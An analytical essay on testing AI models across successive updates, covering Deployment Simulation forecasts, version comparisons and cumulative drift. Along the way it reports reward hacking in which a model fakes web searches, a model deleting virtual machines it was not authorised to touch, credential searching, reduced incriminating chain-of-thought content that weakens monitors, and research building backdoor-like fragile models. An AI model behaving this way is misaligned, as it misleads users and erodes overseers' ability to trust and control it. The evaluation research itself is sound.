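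Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models, because their context and numerical precision are limited. For these models, Agarwal relies on the result that checking properties of neural networks is NP-hard, which means roughly that every known method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) similarly finds that a basic question about the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, is undecidable in general but becomes decidable, though still hard, when the length of the input or the precision of the arithmetic is limited.

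The hardness results concern the worst cases. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two transformers of an idealised kind always behave alike can require exponentially growing memory. It still presents automated verification of transformers in practice as a challenge for researchers, since a particular network may be much easier to check than the worst one. Großmann concedes this too, but denies that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use.

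Agarwal has a separate argument about finite evidence, which is closer to what testers do. For example, a system might receive a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number is above a threshold, which the standard requires to be at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 meets the standard and one with 0.06 does not, but their outputs differ only for inputs in the narrow interval between the two thresholds. Tests outside that interval can't tell them apart, no matter how many are run.

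However, a single question at 0.05 will. Agarwal's general proof avoids this by placing the boundary between good and bad systems in a gap that the tester has left. People who test language models are often in this position because they don't yet know where the important gaps are, though that knowledge could improve. The impossibility results are a good reason to reject any promise of a universal certificate of alignment, but they don't establish how likely a particular network is to do harm after passing a particular set of tests.

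### The inheritance argument

Critics of the retraining reply can now say what is wrong with premise 4, that tests good enough for the original model are good enough for the candidate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A pass supports confidence in an update's values only as well as the same pass supported confidence in the original's.
2. The tests did not verify the original's values.
3. Further training can change dispositions that the tests do not reach.
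4. So an update that passes the same tests has unverified values too.

Step 3 explains why an update does not inherit the original model's track record. By the time of an update, the original may have served hundreds of millions of people for months without serious trouble, which is better evidence than any test before release. That record would carry over if training could affect only what the tests cover. But training can also affect other behavior, so the record applies to the original weights, which are no longer in use.

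*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for this step. It shows that two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still respond differently to the next training step. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights W₁ and the result by another, W₂. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any table that has an inverse. The A and A⁻¹ cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but training will push the weights in a different direction. The paper proves that a suitable choice of A makes the network produce a chosen forbidden output after one training step on harmless data. Testing the network's outputs before that step could not rule this out, even with unlimited questions.

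They also deliberately built language models with this weakness. One version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe replies to 95% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark. After a single training step on 32 everyday instructions, it gave safe replies to fewer than 9%. The ordinary version of the model stayed at about 97% after the same step. When the step used mathematics problems instead, the fragile model still gave safe replies to 92% of the requests.

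Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility is common in normal training, and the stability of their ordinary models gives the reply some support, though a real update takes many steps. The fragile models also failed conspicuously after the update on benchmarks they had passed before it, so a developer who repeated those tests would have caught them. The result is therefore a strong objection to applying an old safety conclusion to a new model, but a much weaker objection to premise 4, which calls for new tests.

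The same applies to a theorem in Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint that deserves caution in any case. The theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. It holds that no algorithm can determine, from a system's certified safety today, whether the system will still be safe after its next change. But a developer who holds back an update can examine the result of training instead of having to predict it.

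### Parity, and what might upset it

If the inheritance argument works, an update that passes its tests is as unverified as the original was, but not necessarily worse. The defender can reply that they claimed only parity with a first release.

This reply seems right as far as it goes. To make drift a separate risk, the critic needs a further premise.

The most promising one is that updates create more occasions for error. In the example above, 2.3% of the updates that passed were shifted. If a developer releases twelve such updates in a year and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.977¹², or about 24%. There is evidence that each round of training can change a model's traits. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) followed 15 traits while models learned new tasks, and found that those related to safety, factual accuracy and control were often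 among the most vulnerable. Supervised fine-tuning changed them most, while reinforcement learning changed them much less, though still measurably.

Someone who agreed to take a 2.3% chance once has not agreed to take it every month, even if each release carries no more risk than the first. A defender can fairly answer that the risk may be smaller than these figures suggest. Most updates involve much less training than the original model did, so 10% may be too high a rate of harmful shifts, and a later update can repair the damage of an earlier one.

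The critic could instead argue that updates get weaker review. If half of the shifted models passed a shorter test, instead of a fifth, 5.5% of the updates that passed would be bad. This would break parity, which depends on using tests of the same quality each time, but whether developers actually review updates less thoroughly is an empirical question.

Finally, people may trust an update because they trusted the original. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term "product drift" for cases in which a provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier, the name a customer's software uses to call it. A hospital that spent months examining a model may keep relying on its original approval after the provider puts another model behind the same name. Some of that trust is reasonable, because an ordinary update starts from the tested weights and probably resembles the original in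 most respects, but the hospital would be wrong to treat that resemblance as a substitute for testing.

The defender can say that this is the hospital's mistake and that clear notice of each update would largely fix it. The mistake still affects how much harm a shift does. Nurses are likely to check the doses a new chatbot recommends, but they may have stopped by its sixth update. The same fault could then hurt more patients than it would have at launch, even if the developer tested both versions equally well.

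## Whether comparing two versions is easier than judging one from scratch

Defenders of retraining can answer the inheritance argument better by comparing versions than by appealing to parity. An update, unlike a first release, has a predecessor that people have already used, often for months, and the developer knows at least some of that predecessor's faults. The developer can therefore ask what has changed instead of whether the new model's values are right. If the old version was acceptable and the new one is no worse, the new one should be acceptable too.

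A comparative evaluation tests whether a new version behaves differently from an earlier one, the baseline. In the simplest case, the developer gives both versions the same prompts, grades the replies the same way and compares the failure rates.

### Why "no worse" is easier to support than "aligned"

The lack of an agreed standard for how a model should behave matters less when comparing two versions. Even if nobody has decided whether the hospital's chatbot should tell the nurse the maximum dose, the developer can still find out that the old version answered 3 times in 100 and the new one 40 times. Someone then has to decide whether the change is for the worse, but they only have to judge the behaviours that changed, which are far fewer than all the things the model might do.

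Comparison can also work with a poor grader, as long as the grader misses the same share of cases in both versions. Suppose it misses half of all flattering replies. If the old version flatters users in 4% of its replies and the new version in 8%, the grader reports 2% and 4%. Both figures are too low, but the developer correctly learns that flattery has doubled. If the new version flatters more subtly, however, and the grader misses three-quarters of its flattering replies, the grader reports 2% for both versions and the developer sees no change.

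Comparing two versions doesn't reveal faults they share. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains an example. In deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to OpenAI's policy on self-harm in 85.6% of its replies. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8%, so anyone who compared only those two would see almost no change. But GPT-5.4 had scored 97.7%, so it is not very reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor. OpenAI prints the scores side by side, so a careful reader can spot the earlier drop.

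The better the evidence about the old version, the more reassuring it is to learn that the new one is no worse. Months of use provide good evidence about common faults that annoy people, but much weaker evidence about faults that users enjoy or never notice.

### Replaying old conversations

The most developed public method of comparison is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

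1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes its own reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, itself a language model, labels each reply against a fixed list of faults. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
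5. After the release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

For example, if the grader finds harassment in 25 of 100,000 regenerated replies, the developer forecasts a rate of 25 per 100,000 after release. If the grader then finds 50 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast was too low by a factor of two.

The method answers one of the objections to counting clean trials, because its prompts match the mix of queries that users sent last month, though that mix may have changed since. The prompts are also real conversations, so they contain little to indicate to the model that it is being tested.

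Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered four "Thinking" models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The study tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and it left out business customers, outside software that calls the model, and any conversation with an attached file.

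### How good the forecasts were

For their main result, Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual tests predicted whether disallowed content would become more or less common from one version to the next. The usual tests are the hard cases whose scores appear in OpenAI's system cards. Of the 13 times the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the usual tests 7 times (54%), hardly better than chance.

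The gap is partly due to one category. Three of the six misses by the usual tests concerned extremism, where every version had a perfect score, so the tests could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 comparisons and the usual tests in 7. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for smaller changes matter too. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation had a more modest advantage, getting the direction right 20 times while the usual tests did so 16 times.

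The forecasts were usually about the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that every fault would stay exactly as common as it had been in GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 faults but scored slightly worse on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, the simulation's own errors are larger than the error from assuming no change. The simulation is still worth using, because a developer who always forecasts no change will never spot a harmful update,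 but a small predicted change is weak evidence of a real one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* correctly reports that the researchers locked in GPT-5.4 forecasts before they could look at usage data, but most of the published results come from a second set of forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

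Nobody fitted the second set of forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI could not have used it to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The March forecasts, which it could have used, did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. The second set beat the usual tests, but its advantage shrank when the researchers corrected mistakes they found after seeing the outcomes. They decline to call the final result confirmatory.

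To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from flaws in the simulation, such as a search tool that behaved differently. These flaws caused the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do next.

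In the same research, failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. (OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.) Comparing failure rates before and after a release is therefore a poor substitute for giving both versions the same conversations. If harassment rises by a third in the week of an update, the cause may be the update or an election, and using the same conversations for both versions rules out the election.

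The method has some built-in limits. It tests a single reply, so it can miss a model that steers a conversation in a bad direction over twenty exchanges, although early trials with several replies did not improve the forecasts. Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on abilities only the new model has. And OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would mean 5,000 occurrences a day at a billion messages a day.

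### Calculator hacking

The method is best known for finding a fault called calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user who believed the model had run a search might reasonably trust the answer more. Like Composer's invalid commands, this was reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted.

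OpenAI did not catch calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The researchers simulated the release afterwards, when they already knew what had gone wrong. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", which gives the impression that the fault was caught in time. Elsewhere in the announcement, it wrote more carefully that the audit "would have surfaced" the fault. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

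*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had held with much older models in 2023 and 2024. In these replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. The users could not have been trying to provoke this fault, because GPT-5.1 didn't exist yet. Ordinary old prompts can therefore expose a new disposition, and an outsider with no access to OpenAI's data could have found this one. With the public data, however, errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and long tasks than for other faults.

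After learning of the fault, OpenAI included it among the deceptive behaviours it tested for in GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0. GPT-5.4's rate in use was 35.2, about three times that of GPT-5.2 and 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and add that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

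In July 2026, OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had improved the simulation by then, and the result may well be right. But an earlier forecast of close to zero had been badly wrong for the same fault, so this one needed checking against real use more than most.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Comparison helps with the missing standard, but it needs even more data than a test of one version. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 conversations and the developer wants to know whether the new one fails twice as often. By the usual conventions, the test should report a difference that isn't there only 5% of the time (its significance level) and should detect a real doubling 80% of the time (its power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of conversations needed for each version is roughly

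n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001, or about 235,000 conversations per version.

In that many conversations, the old version would fail about 24 times and the new one about 47 times. The comparison depends on those 71 failures, and the other 470,000 or so replies add almost nothing. Rarer faults require more conversations. To tell one failure in a million from two in a million, the developer would need 23.5 million conversations per version.

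The formula assumes that the two versions answer unrelated sets of prompts. Deployment Simulation gives them the same prompts, which can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. In the best case, the new version fails in every conversation where the old one fails, so the only differences between them are the new version's extra failures. About 78,000 shared conversations would then be enough. In the worst case, the two versions fail in entirely different conversations, and sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number at all. Because replies vary at random, the number needed is probably somewhere in between.

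A long record of use could also reduce the testing needed, but only if the test measures failures at the rate they occur in real use. If the developer already knew that the old version fails exactly once in 10,000 conversations, it would have to test only the new one, in about 100,000 conversations. But if the simulation's failure rate were off by a factor of 1.5, it could hide much of a doubling or show an increase where there is none. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing simulations of both versions, so it still has to run the old one.

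A developer who tests each version on 20,000 conversations has only about a one in eight chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The test would probably find no significant difference whether or not the update had doubled the rate. To support the claim that an update is no worse, the developer should first decide how large an increase it would tolerate, then show that the real increase is smaller. If the limit is one extra failure in 10,000 and the two versions are equally good, this takes about 157,000 conversations per version. Medical researchers use a similar method to compare new drugs with old ones, and they set the limit before the trial begins.

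### A change that OpenAI found and accepted

OpenAI used Deployment Simulation in its July 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5 as the baseline. For each fault, it applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would split the failures between the two versions at least as unevenly as observed. OpenAI treated a change as significant if this probability was below 0.1, and it did not correct for the number of faults it tested.

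Because there is no correction for multiple tests, false alarms are likely. If a developer tests 20 faults and none has changed, a threshold of 0.1 will produce up to two false alarms on average. OpenAI singled out four changes in ChatGPT conversations, one or two of which may be noise. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. In GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, concealed uncertainty was about 10% less common and false claims of finished work were about 30% less common.

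Still, a lenient threshold seems right for a first look at safety. With a correction, the developer would get fewer false alarms but miss more real changes, and a false alarm only requires a second test.

The more serious finding came from coding work inside OpenAI, where a judge model asked to tell the real record of a task from a simulated one picked the simulated one 42% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. OpenAI simulated the work because a coding model runs commands and edits files, so nobody can safely replay what it did on live systems. Another language model imitated the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

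A monitor rated the severity of each piece of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The model couldn't find them under the names it had, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone.

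GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored how its staff used the model. OpenAI suspects the model's greater persistence is partly responsible. It released the model anyway, on the grounds that the absolute rates were low. It also advised users to supervise the model on long tasks and promised further research.

The simulation detected an unwanted change in how the model tended to behave, real use confirmed it, and OpenAI published the result. But testing did not keep the change out of the released model. Detecting a change prevents harm only if someone is willing to withhold the model, or at least fix the fault before release. A better test would not have changed the outcome here, because OpenAI already had the correct result.

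The decision also brought back the question of how low a rate is low enough, which comparison was supposed to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol had turned out to be worse than its predecessor in this respect, so OpenAI could no longer argue that it was no worse than before and had to argue that the new rate was low enough. A comparison can't settle that, because it depends on how much harm the actions do and how useful the model is. The argument may have been sound, since many people would accept a slightly more reckless assistant that gets far more done. But OpenAI made it after seeing the result, when a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find a low rate acceptable.

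OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times at severity 3, or about once every 740 tasks. OpenAI had lengthened its list of faults since July, so this is not the rate on which it based the earlier decision. At this rate, a single user would rarely see such an action, but a company that runs 100,000 such tasks a week would see about 135 a week.

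By September OpenAI had also tied some of its tests more firmly to a decision. Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before the company's own staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Such a rule lets the tests prevent problems as well as detect them, provided that the company sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps to it.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference is too large to be chance. But a single total would have hidden that Astra, though better overall, searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which matters for security.

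The monitor's reliance on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, also complicates the comparison. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The card contains no evidence that the difference was that large, and Astra also did better in several tests of what a model does rather than what it writes in its reasoning. But the comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

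### When old evidence can count for a new version

So far the old version has served only as something to measure against. Developers would also like its good record to count directly in favour of the new version. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. The old version behaved acceptably across a vast range of situations, most of which no test covers.
2. The new version behaves like the old one.
3. So the new version will behave acceptably in those situations too.

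The argument depends on step 2. If the weights are identical, step 2 is true and nobody needs to check it. After an update, the developer needs evidence for it, usually that the two versions gave similar answers in the tests. But the old record was useful because it covered situations the tests missed. Using the tests to show that the record still applies in those situations is circular, because the developer has to assume that the similarity extends beyond the tests, and the test results can't establish that by themselves.

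Random sampling avoids this circularity for common faults. If a developer replays 200,000 conversations drawn at random from real use and finds no instance of a new fault, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the fault's rate in similar conversations is below about 1 in 67,000, assuming the grader would have recognised it. The test gives no such assurance about rarer faults or about situations missing from the old conversations.

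For those situations the developer needs some reason other than matching answers to expect the two versions to behave similarly. The content of the training might provide one. If an update consisted of a few thousand examples of shorter, plainer replies, it seems unlikely to have changed how the model would handle a company's bank account. The ordinary models in Bakman and colleagues' experiment support this expectation, since they went on refusing after a harmless training step, but the fragile ones show that it isn't guaranteed to hold.

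Another possible reason to trust the simulation is its track record. If it had correctly predicted how fifty updates in a row would behave, that would be a good reason to trust its prediction for the fifty-first, even without a theory of why it works. The public record so far covers only a few updates. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, and it promised to make such checks a priority. Such checks can also miss problems, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after a release to keep the numbers comparable. If a grader can't recognise some kind of manipulation, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

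Anthropic's proposal to apply an existing risk assessment to later models within a specified scope faces the same difficulty. The assessment may reasonably carry over for small changes if the scope depends on things the company can establish independently, such as how much extra training a model has had or which tools it can use. But if a model falls within the scope because it passed the same behavioural tests, the old assessment adds little evidence beyond those test results.

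Carrying over a finding of risk from one version to the next is much safer than carrying over a clean result. OpenAI treated the August versions of GPT-5.6 as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, as it had treated the July versions, and kept the same safeguards. If the August versions were in fact less dangerous, OpenAI would have blocked some harmless requests unnecessarily. A developer who wrongly carries over a clean result releases a fault that nobody looked for.

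## How small approved changes add up

A popular chatbot goes through many versions, and a developer who compares each one only with the last may miss a larger change across them. Even if no version differs importantly from the one before, the small differences may add up, so the latest version may behave quite differently from the first.

### Ten approvals and an eight-point loss

Suppose the hospital's chatbot refers 97% of questions about doses to a pharmacist, and the developer approves any update that lowers this share by no more than one percentage point. If each of the next ten updates lowers it by 0.8 points, all ten pass and the chatbot ends up referring 89%, though nobody approved an eight-point loss. In general, if each update may lower the share by up to δ points, n updates can lower it by up to n × δ points.

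The example assumes that every update pushes in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to add or subtract 0.8 points, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical distance from the starting point after ten updates would be 0.8 × √10, or about 2.5 points. Small changes are therefore much more worrying when something keeps pushing them in one direction. Training on users' satisfaction could do this, since each round would reward the same habit of giving way to users.

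Real tolerances may also be wider than one point. OpenAI calls a new version "comparable" to the last when the difference between them is not statistically significant. Its May 2026 card counted GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable on hateful content, although the score fell from 90.4% to 82.7%. OpenAI used McNemar's exact test, which counts only the conversations where one version passed and the other failed. If the versions are equally good, each of these conversations is like a coin toss. The chance that all of them favor the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, for five conversations and 3.1% for six, so a difference needs at least six to be significant at the usual 5% level.

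A new version can therefore fail five conversations that the old one passed, and the drop may still not be statistically significant. Five failures lower the score more on a smaller test. OpenAI's extremism scores are all consistent with a test of 53 conversations (50/53 is 94.3%, 49/53 is 92.5%), where five failures lower the score by 9.4 percentage points. On a test of that size, a score could in theory fall from 100% to 53% over five updates without any single drop being statistically significant. Comparing the fifth update with the original would reveal the loss.

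### Fifty updates and a missed shift

Some shifts are large enough to matter by themselves, and the tests simply miss them. Suppose that 5% of updates carry a harmful shift in values and that the tests catch 80% of those. (These figures are again only illustrations.) Each update then has a 1% chance of bringing in a shift that nobody notices. Over 50 updates, the chance that at least one gets through is

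1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or about 40%. At the rate at which OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in the summer of 2026, 50 updates would take a little over four years. At Cursor's pace of one every five hours, they would take ten days.

The calculation assumes that missing a shift in one update doesn't change the chance of missing one in another. That is probably false, because successive updates share training methods, data and tests. Without this assumption, the expected number of missed shifts over 50 updates is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 1%, if a miss in one update always means a miss in all 50, to 50%, if no series of updates ever contains more than one.

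Suppose that all the shifts in a lineage are of one kind, and that the tests always catch four kinds out of five and never catch the fifth. The chance that at least one shift gets through is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18%. But a lineage with the undetectable kind would pick up 2.5 shifts on average, quite possibly all in the same direction. Shared blind spots therefore make it more likely that no shift gets through, but they also make the total drift larger when any do.

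Comparing each version only with the last also gives the tests just one chance to catch a shift. Once the developer releases a shifted version, it becomes the baseline, and later versions with the same fault look unchanged.

### ChatGPT's scores from March to August

OpenAI's August 2026 card includes scores for five successive default models on the same measure, so it offers some evidence of whether small losses add up in practice. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed OpenAI's policy on some of its deliberately difficult tests.

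| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 98.7 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2 | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Non-violent crime | 93.4 | 95.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
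| Hateful content, with images | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

The scores rise and fall, with no steady decline. The card has 15 such tests, covering disallowed content, images and simulated conversations. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, seven scores rose, by an average of 6.0 points, and eight fell, by an average of 2.4 points. If every update had done a little damage, the results would look worse than this.

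One score, for hateful content with images, fell at every step, by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 points. A one-point tolerance would have allowed each drop, but together they total 1.2 points and raise the failure rate from 0.2% to 1.4%. This steady decline may well be luck. Five scores in random order fall at every step once in 120 times, so the chance of at least one such run among 15 tests is about one in eight.

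Small changes can also add up across categories within a single step. In the last step, from the June update to GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 of the 15 scores fell, but OpenAI found only three of the drops statistically significant. If the two models were equally good and each score had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more would fall only about once in 270 comparisons. A reader who checks the categories one at a time can therefore miss a slight general decline.

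There are reasons not to make too much of this. Several scores had peaked in June, and unusually high scores tend to fall back. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than the June update on five of six tests of how the model treats teenagers, an area where OpenAI had added safety training data. Perhaps the model improved where OpenAI was trying to improve it and slipped a little elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to replace GPT-5.5 Instant rather than update it.

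### When the measure changes too

OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in the August table, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. On self-harm in simulated conversations, for example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), 92.4% in the May card and 81.6% in the August card. The direction of a change can also reverse, as when GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.1 points below GPT-5.3 Instant in May but 2.3 points above it in August.

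On the August measure, the score rose by 8.5 points across GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. The cards published at their launches listed scores of 91.1%, 91.3% and 90.1%, respectively, so someone comparing only those cards might conclude that nothing had changed.

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. OpenAI introduced its current ones because models had come close to perfect scores on the old ones. But it builds them around cases that its existing models handle badly. This can favour new models, because the tests include many cases where a new model can improve and few where only the new model goes wrong.

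A change of measure can also split the record of a long decline. In the May card, the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and then 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The total drop was 11.4 points, and OpenAI did not find the last step significant. This decline is much closer to the hospital example than anything in the August table, which starts at GPT-5.3 Instant and so leaves out the first half of the decline. The table does include the recovery, when the late May update raised the score from 82.9% to 99.1%.

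The simplest solution is to retest the old versions whenever the test changes, as OpenAI did for the models in its August table. The developer has to keep the old weights and the means to run them, which is a modest cost for a large company.

### How far training moves a model's opinions

Scores on safety tests are at best indirect evidence of values. Two studies measured the opinions models express and examined which parts of training change them.

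Bhatia and colleagues found that a small model shifted early in supervised fine-tuning, and the same shifts appeared in the three larger models they trained. The models moved towards the opinions in their data. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. This suggests that a shift levels off once the model resembles its data, so ten updates on similar data should not move it ten times as far. It also suggests that a single short update can cause most of the shift.

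Later training on standard preference data moved opinions less. To test whether the data or the method was responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. DPO, a method that trains directly on such pairs without a separate scoring model, raised a model's support for immigration by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning that penalises distance from a reference copy of the model left support unchanged on the same data. So two updates with identical data can move a model's opinions by very different amounts.

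In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They used these questions to make 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three base models on each set, using five sequences of training methods.

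All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training covered. If 70% of the examples favoured one group, for instance, the resulting model would typically side with that group more than 70% of the time. The models leaned the same way on questions outside the training, though less strongly. The exaggeration also appeared when the researchers started from models that already had chatbot training, which makes the result more relevant to updates than experiments on base models alone.

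This matters across successive versions because developers can train a new model on an older one's output. If each model leans further than its data and then supplies the data for the next, the lean could grow with every version. Neither study tested a series of models like this, but Liu and colleagues tested a single step. They had models with known leanings answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models picked up some of the original model's lean, although the data contained no explicit questions about opinions. A shift may therefore pass from one version to the next even when the developer builds the next one from scratch, which is another reason to doubt that updates are independent.

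### Medical devices approved by comparison

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a procedure known as 510(k) to clear medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared this way between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one earlier device but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with a recorded ancestor, at least 52 went back to products from before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe. Twelve descended from meshes that later came off the market because of serious flaws in their design or materials.

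A chain can also end far from where it began. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a tumour test that the FDA cleared in 2008 because it was equivalent to software for diagnosing autoimmune disease. The FDA had cleared that software as equivalent to a kit that screens for illegal drugs. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) point out that equivalence shows only that a device is no worse than the one before it, but they add that laboratory testing deals effectively with small-scale creep in most cases.

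The comparison with AI is imperfect. AI developers can rerun thousands of tests on every update, whereas a new clinical trial for every mesh would be slow and expensive. But an update starts from its predecessor's weights, so it probably inherits hidden faults more reliably than a mesh that copies only part of an earlier design.

### Keeping the first version as a baseline

A developer can guard against small changes adding up by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. In the hospital example, the second update would fail because it is 1.6 points below the original. Comparing with the original also gives the tests more chances to catch a shift. If each test independently catches 80% of shifts, two tests miss only one in 25.

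Medical regulators use versions of this idea. The FDA told manufacturers who modify their own devices to compare each change with the version the agency last cleared, not with the last modified one. In later guidance, the FDA also asks them to assess their changes together, according to AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*. But each newly cleared version becomes the baseline for later changes, so small changes can still add up from one clearance to the next.

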